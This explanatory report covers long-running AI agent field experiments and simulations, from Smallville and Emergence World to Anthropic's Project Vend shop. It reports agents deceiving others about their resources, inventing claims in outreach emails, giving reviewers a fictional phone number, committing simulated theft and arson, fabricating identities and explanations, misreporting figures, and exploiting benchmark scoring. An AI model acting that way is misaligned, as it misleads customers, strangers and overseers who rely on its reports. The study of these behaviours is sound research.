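# Field experiments with long-running autonomous AI agents

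## What counts as a field experiment with an autonomous agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. In a field experiment, the agent deals with real people, real money or public platforms for days or longer. Companies, researchers and hobbyists have run such experiments since 2024. Agents have managed an office shop, a leased store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Others have raised money for charity, posted on a social network built for agents, held cryptocurrency or traded with real funds. In each case an operator, the person or organisation that sets up the agent and pays for it, could step in.

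These runs make good stories, which people tend to repeat without the details of the set-up. Readers need some idea of how an agent works, and what happens to it when it runs for longer than a few hours, to judge them.

### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. If it writes "order 24 cans of cola", nothing happens. To turn it into an agent, a programmer gives it tools, which are functions for actions such as searching the web, sending an email or changing a price. The model requests an action, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

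A program counts as an agent if it chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps beforehand. A program that emails a wholesaler every Monday is a workflow, even if a language model writes the email. An agent might order on Monday, skip a week, raise the price or ask the customers what they want. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound because each step builds on the result of the last. Anthropic therefore suggests stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of passes through the loop. Running a shop has no final step, so an agent doing it continues until someone ends the run.

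The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, tools, memory files, schedules and any supervising agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so the engineers built resets into the scaffold. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, and the resets became useless. A field result therefore applies to a model and a scaffold together, and changing either one may change the result.

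### The context window and what falls out of it

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the software has to send it everything it needs to know about the shop with each call. The maximum size of that text is called the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. Instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's own replies all take up room in it. Developers measure its size in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Many Claude models have a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and the newest have a million. OpenAI's page on its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens.

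A context window of a million tokens can be too small to hold a month of an agent's work. Suppose an agent takes one step every five minutes and each step adds 1,000 tokens. It would fill a 200,000-token window in under 17 hours and a million-token window in three and a half days. In thirty days it would produce about 8.6 million tokens. These rates are invented, but even if both were halved, the month's work would not fit in the larger window.

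Models also have trouble before the context window is full. Anthropic describes "context rot," in which a model recalls any one item in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The decline is gradual and varies between models, but it appears in all of them.

Engineers have two main remedies for the limited context window, and most long runs need at least one. With compaction, the model summarises the conversation when the window is nearly full, and a new window starts from the summary. The summary leaves things out, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to tell in advance which details later steps will need. The other remedy is memory, which consists of notes that the agent writes to storage outside the window and reads back later. A note helps only if the agent wrote it and then looks it up at the right moment.

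The scaffold is easy to see in OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, because it consists of plain text files. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Northeastern University's Bau Lab, one file sets out the agent's personality, another its rules of conduct, and a third holds its long-term memory. The agent must write down anything it needs to remember. It keeps dated daily logs and from time to time copies what seems important from them into the long-term file. It can also rewrite any of these files, so after some months it may be following instructions it partly wrote itself.

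### The heartbeat

A chatbot runs only when someone sends it a message. An agent meant to work unprompted needs a timer, called a heartbeat, that wakes it at fixed intervals to look for work. By default, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* wakes the agent every 30 minutes. The standard prompt tells the agent to follow a checklist file strictly and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software hides from the user. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, for a rival framework, allows intervals as short as 60 seconds.

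Each time an agent wakes, its operator pays for another call to the model. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to development and nearly all the rest to checking whether Apple had finished its review. Operators thus have a reason to make each wake cheaper. OpenClaw offers a setting that does this by starting every heartbeat without any conversation history, so the agent has less information when it wakes.

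### One drink order, step by step

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) illustrates these parts. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its prompt included the approximate capacity of a slot in the machine (10 items) and of the storeroom (30 of each product). Andon Labs employees physically restocked the shop. The agent had note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window.

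Suppose a customer in a shop like that one writes in the office chat on a Monday that the cola has run out. The software adds the message to the window and calls the model, which requests the stock notes. The notes show no cola in the machine or the storeroom. The model then requests an email to the wholesaler for 24 cans, and the software sends it and returns a confirmation. On the last pass, the model writes a reply telling the customer to expect cola on Thursday. Every pass added text to the window, and the order now takes up two or three lines of it.

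On Tuesday, dozens of people haggle over discounts, someone asks for an exotic snack, and the agent reads long web pages about suppliers. The context window fills, and the software compacts it into a summary. The summary keeps the cash balance, the new prices and the fact that cola sells well, but omits Monday's order for 24 cans. On Wednesday another customer complains about the empty slot, and the model receives much the same text as on Monday, which says that cola is popular and out of stock, with none on the way. It orders 24 more cans. On Thursday, 48 cans arrive at a shop that has room for 40, and the shop has paid for both orders.

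The agent acted reasonably on Wednesday, given the text in its context window. It would have avoided the mistake if it had written a note on Monday and read it on Wednesday. It would also have had to delete the note after the delivery, because a stale line reading "24 cans on the way" would keep it from reordering and leave the slot empty for weeks. The log on the operator's server may contain a complete record of the first order, but that record has no effect on the agent until some step loads it into the context window.

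### Benchmarks, field experiments and deployments

Much of the evidence about agents comes from simulated benchmarks, tests in which software plays the part of the customers, the suppliers or the market. Their strength is that anyone can run the same test on another model, but they take work to build. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the developers collected realistic workflows, rebuilt them in reproducible environments and defined the final state that counts as success. They then audited the tasks, because strong agents sometimes exploit vague scoring rules to earn credit without completing the job.

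Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can mislead in both directions. A task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough for developers to train a model on, which flatters the model. On the other side, an agent able to do the work may fail because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps out bots) blocks its way. Their complement to benchmarks is what they call the open-world evaluation: one long, messy task, or a handful, which people assess mainly by reading the agent's logs. They classify runs along five dimensions:

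- whether the run involves live users or services;
- how long and complex the task is;
- how few tasks there are;
- whether people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test;
- whether the verdict rests on close reading or on an aggregate score.

No single feature determines whether a project with a long-running autonomous agent counts as a field experiment, but the project must involve outsiders, money or a public platform. A project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, does not qualify because it ran in a closed computing environment and involved none of these.

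Most of the cases also lack what "experiment" usually implies in medicine or economics, which is a comparison where chance decides who gets which treatment. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) does have one. From 1 May to 30 September 2026, it randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to a sales agent or a comparison group, and returning visitors stayed in the same group. This gives a proper estimate of what the agent adds, but only for the narrow job of talking to shoppers in a chat window, using each store's existing catalogue, prices and policies. The estimate doesn't cover running a whole shop, and nobody has yet randomly assigned a hundred shops to human or AI managers.

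In an ordinary commercial deployment, the company wants work done, and learning about the agent is a by-product. Companies tend to supervise such agents closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, about 93% served human users and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the output. The survey is from 2025 and drew on the researchers' own networks and on agent-building events, so the exact percentages deserve little weight in late 2026. Even so, an agent that runs a shop for a month takes far more than ten steps.

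Whether a deployment counts as an experiment depends partly on how it is documented. Anthropic, for example, used agents to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser in order to ship fixes. Kapoor and colleagues count such efforts as evaluations only if someone documents the agent's role systematically and in public.

### What an open setting adds

People have aims of their own that the programmer of a simulated customer may not foresee. Employees in Anthropic's office began trying to make the shop agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, some to get discounts and others just to see what would happen.

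An agent in a field experiment can also do things that a restart won't undo, such as paying a supplier or emailing a stranger, whereas a benchmark resets after every run. These actions may harm people who never heard of the experiment. In the AI Village, a project that gives models from several companies a shared chat and public goals, agents tried to send about 300 emails as outreach for two of the goals. Most of the emails contained invented claims. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that only dozens got through, because the agents had made up the other addresses.

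These agents also work without a task list. Andon Labs told its shopkeeper agent to generate profits, and the Village team told its agents things like "build an audience on Substack", a newsletter platform. Neither instruction specifies what to do each day, so the agent has to notice for itself when a price is too low or a plan has stalled. Noticing such problems is a large part of a manager's job, and short tests seldom cover it. *Emergence World* (2026) adds that some behaviour shows up only over weeks or months, as an agent's memory drifts and other agents react to it. The paper frames much of this as open questions, including whether early behaviour predicts the later course of a run.

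Openness can also make results impossible for the observer to compare, even when two operators give the same instruction. The internet changes between runs, and a later agent may find an account of an earlier run online.

### Four questions for every case

The cases differ so much that a reader needs a common way to compare them. Four questions are enough: what did the agent control, for how long, who could step in, and how did the operator measure success?

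Agents often control less than headlines suggest. The office shop had real customers and real prices, but its purchasing was partly staged. The agent's email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent.

An experiment's length in calendar days can overstate how long its agents were active. The AI Village ran from April to December 2025, about 270 days, but its agents worked only on weekdays and at first for just two hours a day. They pursued 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each, which comes to between 320 and 1,280 hours of activity, at most a fifth of the elapsed time. An agent that is inactive for most of the day also meets fewer of the problems that a business open around the clock would have.

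People intervene in several ways, and reports do not always separate them. Restocking a fridge was part of the design, since the agent has no hands. Rescuing a stuck agent and restraining one are two other kinds of intervention. The Village team says that from July to September it stepped in only to set new goals and when agents gave up or met technical difficulties they could not overcome. But it also stopped agents from misleading study participants about payment and ethics approval. In the App Store test, Kapoor and colleagues counted one avoidable intervention, after the agent lost track of where certain credentials were stored. They warn that without careful records of such help, headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy.

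The bank balance from one run does little to predict the balance from the next, even though a balance seems the easiest measure of success. The Village counted dollars, guests and subscribers, but its own viewers were often the customers and the audience. A good outcome can also hide bad conduct. The app reached the App Store, but according to the logs, the agent had given Apple's reviewers a fictional phone number.

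The table places the office shop and the Village by duration and resources, next to other kinds of run.

| Run | Kind | Duration | Resources | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Field experiment | About a month in 2025 | Starting cash, a small fridge and storeroom, control of prices, staff chat, human labour for restocking | Anthropic |
| AI Village | Field experiment | April to December 2025, two to five hours each weekday | For each agent a computer, internet access and a Google workspace, plus a shared chat | Tekofsky |
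| Sales agent on 100 websites | Deployment with random assignment | 153 days in 2026 | A chat window and each store's catalogue, prices and policies | *Selling in the Wild* |
| C compiler | Long run in a closed environment | Weeks of agent time | About $20,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Typical business agent, 2025 | Ordinary deployment | Ten steps or fewer before a human intervenes, in 68% of systems | Mostly off-the-shelf models with hand-written prompts | Pan and colleagues |

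## Simulated towns and Minecraft societies of agents

Before companies gave agents shops and bank accounts, researchers put them in game worlds, where a bad decision harmed nobody. The best known of these worlds is Smallville, a village in the style of the game The Sims. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled it with 25 characters, all running on a version of ChatGPT. They wrote a paragraph about each character's job, family and acquaintances, then ran the simulation for two days of game time. The researchers use verbs such as "invite" and "remember" as shorthand, as one would when describing a cartoon character.

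### How a Smallville character remembers

A character's history soon outgrows the context window, so the team stored it outside, in a list called the memory stream. Each entry is a plain sentence with a time stamp, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Whenever the character has to act or speak, the software scores every entry and puts the highest-scoring ones that fit into the prompt. Three quantities make up the score:

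- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the entry, so it falls by half a percent an hour.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each entry when it is new. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8.
- **Relevance** is closeness in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are.

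The software rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weight.

Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, has only three entries in her stream, and a customer asks whether she has plans for Valentine's Day. The hours, ratings and similarities below are invented.

| Entry | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score after rescaling |
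|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.00 + 0.17 + 0.00 = 1.17 |
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 3 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.91 + 0.00 + 0.23 = 1.14 |
| Isabella and Maria are planning a party | 24 | 0.887 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 |

The party comes first although it is the oldest entry. Rescaling makes small differences large. The party's raw recency is only 0.11 below the refrigerator's, but after rescaling this lowers its score by a full point. If the list also held an entry from two days earlier, the reduction would be about half a point. An entry's score therefore depends on what else the character has stored.

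Agents that only retrieved memories gave shallow answers. When an interviewer asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. The team then added reflection. Once the importance ratings of recent entries added up to more than 150, the software gave the model the latest 100 entries and prompted it for three questions those entries could answer. It retrieved memories for each question, had the model draw conclusions from them, and stored the conclusions as new entries. This happened two or three times a day. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

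Planning keeps a character from repeating plausible actions. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one, because eating lunch is plausible at each of those times. The model therefore drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then splits these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. If something unexpected happens, it rewrites the rest of the plan.

Park and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing components to measure what each contributed. They interviewed the characters, and 100 people ranked the versions' answers by believability. The team turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. The full version scored 29.9, the version without reflection 26.9, the version without reflection or planning 25.6, and the version with no memory stream 21.2. Crowd workers who wrote answers in character scored 23.0,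 not significantly better than the version with no memory stream.

The ranking is convincing, but the test was narrower than it seems. Every version answered from memories that the full version had collected, so no weakened version had to get through two days on its own. The raters also judged whether the answers were believable, not whether the characters acted sensibly.

### The Valentine's Day party

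At the start, only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a party on 14 February. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it. The team checked each claim against the memory stream to rule out invention. Five of the 12 others who had heard about the party came. Of the remaining seven, three said they had conflicts, and four told an interviewer they were interested but had not planned to come on the day. News of a candidate for mayor spread from one character to eight.

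The characters also made mistakes. Tom told an interviewer that he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The software had retrieved his memory of planning the discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party. Characters also walked into shops after closing time and entered an occupied one-person bathroom, apparently because "dorm bathroom" suggests a room for several people.

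The characters were also too agreeable. Others suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely said no. Later she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that makes chat models polite and helpful. In Smallville this only made the simulation less realistic, but an agent running a shop can lose money if it rarely refuses suggestions.

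### Project Sid

Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Project Sid*, moved the idea to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft things from them. Their company, Altera, ran groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. Minecraft doesn't pause while a model thinks, so the team built each agent out of ten modules that run at the same time and share one record of the agent's state. This lets fast modules react while slower ones plan.

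Parallel modules can contradict each other. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, her speech module may answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he doesn't have. To prevent this, Altera added a central module, the cognitive controller, which makes one decision from a filtered summary of the agent's state. The speech and action modules then work from that decision. Another module compares each action's expected result with its actual result, so that an agent can detect, for example, that it failed to pick something up.

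To test specialisation, the team placed 30 agents with the same personality in one village for 20 minutes. Each agent repeatedly chose its own small goals, and the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the agent's role from these goals. Farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths appeared, and most agents kept their roles. When the team removed the module that lets agents model what others are doing, the roles became alike and changed often. Scouts and strategists appeared when the village was told to become a military society, and curators and collectors appeared when it was given an artistic goal.

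The tax test had the best controls. Twenty-five agents were required by law to put 20% of their goods in a community chest, and they contributed about that much. Three other agents campaigned for or against the tax. Halfway through the 20-minute run, the agents voted on amendments, and an agent acting as election manager rewrote the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the tax rate fell to 5–10% and contributions fell to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners pushed contributions up. When the team froze the law so that votes had no effect, contributions stayed level, which shows that the agents were responding to the law itself. When the team removed the social, goal and grounding modules, contributions rose whichever side campaigned. The team ran each condition four times.

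The evidence on religion is much weaker. It comes from a single run. The team limited it to 500 agents because the server could not keep up with more than 1,000, and agents sometimes stopped responding. The team created 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and counted how many other agents used its vocabulary. The number was still rising after two hours, but it could not fall, because an agent who said "Pastafarian" once counted as a convert permanently. An agent who said "pasta" counted as an indirect convert. The team did not do a comparison run without priests.

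### Five towns, four models

Smallville lasted two game days and the Minecraft runs a few hours at most, while the company Emergence AI ran its towns for 15 days. *Emergence World* placed ten agents in each of five copies of a town with the same rules, roles and starting credits. Four of the towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed the models. Agents had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and those whose energy reached zero were "dead" and out of the simulation. Agents could also propose laws, which needed 70% of the votes to pass.

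| Town | Agents left after 15 days | Punches, thefts and arsons | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352, or 237 in the paper | 12 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's post on *Emergence World*, and the deceptions from the paper. The post and the paper give conflicting accounts of the mixed town. The paper also lists 28 fires set by an arsonist named Flora in one place and 56 in another. The company says it ran each set-up several times with similar overall outcomes, but it reports only one run of each.

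The deceptions qualify the Claude town's clean record. Typically an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down, while the ledger showed unspent credits. The researchers had a model flag suspicious messages, then checked them against the logs. Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town were confirmed. The Claude town's total is also inflated, because a lie broadcast to five neighbours counts five times.

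The company's most ambitious claim is that safety depends on an agent's neighbours as well as on its model. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but in the mixed town one of them threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down the Claude agent's home. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. However, three acts by one Claude agent are too few to establish a trend. Part of the fall in Grok's violations may come from the roles, because Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed town. Testing this would take further runs with the roles shuffled among the models.

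### How much of this emerged?

All three teams use the word "emergent" for behaviour that nobody scripted, but they had supplied a lot beforehand in their prompts. Isabella's starting memories included her plan for a party, and Maria's included her crush on Klaus. Maria and Klaus came together and were two of the five guests. The Minecraft villagers started out with the locations of a farm, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ores, which already suggests roles such as farmer and miner. Their prompt also told them to keep a goal until they had achieved it, which helps explain why their roles lasted. It can't be the whole explanation, because roles drifted in the version without the social module. The anti-tax campaigner's description said that the tax rate should be about 5–10%, and the rate ended up in that range.

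*Emergence World* seeded even more of its agents' behaviour through prompts. On the first day in the Claude town, an agent named Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax", and the town adopted it. Flora's role description asked for taxes and penalties, and for an economy "where doing nothing is expensive". The researchers single out one agent's monument to dead residents as constructive behaviour that short tests miss, but that agent's role was to preserve the town's history and create rituals. The prompts also seeded crime. The instructions listed punching as a way to gain influence, though the next sentence described violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to use physical confrontations.

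In the most widely repeated episode, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Verdict quoted the company's description of this as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". Mira was using an existing rule that allowed residents to vote to delete one another.

Much of the rest comes from the models' training data. One Smallville character said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the training data included the economist of that name. The data also covers Valentine's parties, constitutions and tax revolts. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents cannot show how democracy or money arises from nothing, because their models learned from people who already had both.

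The removal tests support a narrower claim. Information passed between agents and changed what they did, although nobody scripted who would hear about the party or how the tax vote would go. This worked less well, or not at all, when a component was missing. The choice of model also mattered. With identical prompts, the Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, while the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns added none. The textbook chapter *Emergent Behavior in Multi-LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes emergent simulations from those in which agents have assigned roles. Read strictly, this distinction makes *Emergence World* a role-playing simulation. Its results are therefore better evidence of how four models play the same ten parts than of "what kind of world each one builds", as Fortune (2026) put it.

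### What a sandbox leaves out

Money in these worlds has no use outside them. Simulating two days in Smallville cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars, but the characters did not have to earn any of it. The Minecraft villagers paid their taxes even though there were no police. The test therefore shows how well a model follows a rule in its prompt, but very little about how it behaves when it could profit from cheating. Simulated shops such as Vending-Bench add bills and suppliers.

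Agents in these simulations also don't meet strangers. *Emergence World* gave its agents live news and internet access, but everyone they dealt with in town was another agent whose role the same team had assigned. Nobody tested them for fun, the way Anthropic's staff tested the agent running the office shop.

Finally, the operator can always restart the simulation. *Emergence World* calls some of its votes irreversible, since a passed proposal could delete an agent. The deletion would be permanent only within that run, and the researchers ran each town several times from the same starting point. Some damage was temporary even within a run, as arson closed a building for only four hours.

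## Project Vend: a language model runs an office shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office. Unlike the simulated towns, the shop had unscripted customers and stock that cost money. It opened in the lunchroom in spring 2025 with a small fridge, a few baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. By December, the project also had machines in New York and London, and Claudius had operated for three weeks in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal.

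### Who Andon Labs is

Andon Labs built the hardware and software for the shop. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists it as a ten-person San Francisco company founded in 2023. According to AI Engineer, Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg started it under the name Vectorview, and Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder. Petersson is now chief executive and Backlund chief technology officer.

Andon Labs' first business was testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic was an early customer. One such ability is gathering money and other resources over a long period. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview, Backlund explains why a vending machine suits this kind of test. A badly run online shop may never get a visitor, but people walk past even a badly run machine, so the experimenters learn something early. Andon Labs first built a simulated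 version, Vending-Bench. The founders then wanted a real machine. They recall in Latent Space's *Reality* that they expected vandals at any public site, so they pitched the idea to Anthropic, which gave them space.

The founders believe that companies will stop keeping humans in the loop once agents work a thousand times faster than people, and they want to find the safety problems before then. They also have a commercial stake in the outcome, since their directory entry advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". This is a reason to treat their more optimistic forecasts with some caution.

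### Phase one: a month with Claude Sonnet 3.7

The first agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told in its prompt that it owned the machine, that it should generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could ask Andon Labs questions for free but had to pay an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking. The prompt Anthropic published has placeholders for the starting balance and the fee. In addition to using its notes and simulated email, the agent could search the web, talk to customers on the office chat platform Slack, and change prices at the checkout. Anthropic also told it that it could sell things other than ordinary snacks.

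The agent did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. When another employee suggested taking pre-orders, the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service in the chat. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Lewis-Kraus adds in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that it declined to stock broadswords and flails.

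The agent was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus went from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay through the payment app Venmo, into an account it had made up.

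The most costly mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Colleagues wanted cubes too, and the agent began quoting prices without checking what the cubes cost. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent then offered for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports a 17% drop in one day in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* reports that between 13 March and 17 April 2025, net worth declined after the agent bought cubes, recovered briefly, then dropped sharply. Anthropic's text gives no total, but the news site ITC.ua put the loss at $200.

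Customers also talked the agent into issuing discount codes, which others then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. Some employees invented codes, and one of them got 100% off. The agent gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a colleague got $200 out of the agent by claiming it had promised a discount earlier.

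### A staff discount when everyone is staff

The agent offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them asked whether this made sense when 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. If the shop bought a can for $2.00 and listed it at $2.50 (hypothetical figures), it would earn 50 cents at full price. The discount would lower the price to $1.875, and the shop would lose 12.5 cents.

A shop can afford such sales if they are rare. If 10 of every 100 customers are staff, the shop takes in 90 × $2.50 + 10 × $1.875 = $243.75 for cans that cost $200, and keeps $43.75. If 99 are staff, it takes in $2.50 + 99 × $1.875, or about $188, and loses about $12. At these prices, the shop loses money once staff make up more than 80% of customers, because the 62.5-cent discount, averaged over all customers, then exceeds the 50-cent margin.

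To earn its old 50 cents on a staff sale, the shop could raise the list price to $3.33, and 99 customers in 100 would then pay the original $2.50 after the discount.

The agent told the employee that this was an excellent point. After more discussion it announced a plan to simplify pricing and drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase. These may partly explain the reversal, since the plan could have dropped out of the context window.

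Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run the shop. It also argued that better prompts, search tools and customer records would fix many of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

### 31 March to 1 April

The most puzzling events of the first phase lasted less than two days. On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

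The agent's emails grew stranger overnight. According to Lewis-Kraus, it complained to Andon Labs about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone" and claimed that it had phoned the main office. Backlund replied that the agent had hallucinated the call and that the company did not have a main office. The agent then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons.

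By the morning of 1 April, the agent was writing as if it were human. It told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry parcels, the agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

The agent used April Fool's Day to explain why it had believed it was a person. It recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe this as a joke. No such meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

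Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, because it presented Slack to the agent as email. When CBS News asked about the blazer more than six months later, Graham said, "we just genuinely don't know."

One guess is that the confusion lasted because the agent had to continue a text that already included Sarah. An invented phone call and an invented visit were consistent with a text in which the agent had human colleagues and conversations. The April Fool story was also false, but it may have ended the confusion because it explained all the earlier claims and let the agent return to writing ordinary messages. This guess doesn't explain why the agent first mentioned Sarah.

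Anthropic declined to draw a general conclusion from one incident, but noted that if many businesses ran on similar models, the same fault could appear in several of them at once. In another well-known story, the shopkeeper reports a $2 fee to the FBI as cybercrime, but this happened in the simulation and no email was sent.

### Phase two: new tools and a manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the shop after April, so the second phase has no exact starting date. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, but did not train a special shopkeeping model or add new defences against manipulation. They also opened a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

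Most of the new tools addressed a specific failure from the first phase. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell below cost by accident. A customer database tracked orders and suppliers. Payment links let the agent collect money before it ordered a special item. The agent could also now compare prices in a web browser and set itself reminders. It still could not pay for anything, so that a human would check each purchase.

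Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper had to report to it in a Slack channel. In one message, Seymour Cash celebrated $408.75 of revenue and declared that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. It also reported $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

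After the manager agent started work, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The manager refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, or more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than the discounts they replaced. A $10 item sold at a 25% discount still brings in $7.50, while a refunded one brings in nothing. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its manager. On some nights the two agents messaged each other until morning, drifting from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". This continued until Anthropic wrote firmer prompts.

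A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. Its most popular custom product was a branded stress ball. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports a margin of over 40% for the stress ball, based on Anthropic's charts, and a loss of 50% on each hat with the shop's own name on it. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to put logos on them in-house.

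The combined weekly results improved over time. The Decoder describes heavy losses in April and May, then swings in both directions, then steady weekly profits from October to December. Anthropic doesn't say whether these profits account for the cost of running the models.

### Why Anthropic credits the checklist

In the first phase, the agent answered product requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Quoted prices and waiting times went up, but they were realistic. Anthropic gives this change much of the credit for the agent's improvement and compares it to bureaucracy, in which procedures serve as an institution's memory and keep employees from repeating common mistakes.

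The checklist probably helped more than the manager because it gave the agent a missing fact, the cost of the item, before it named a price. The manager added a second opinion from the same underlying model, which Anthropic says shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. The company thinks Clothius worked better partly because its job was separate from the shopkeeper's, which let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink.

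This remains a judgment by the people who ran the shop. They changed the model, tools, prompts and number of machines over the same months, and never ran shops with and without the checklist side by side. Anthropic also admits that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits however the shop was managed.

### Onions, a guard and an election

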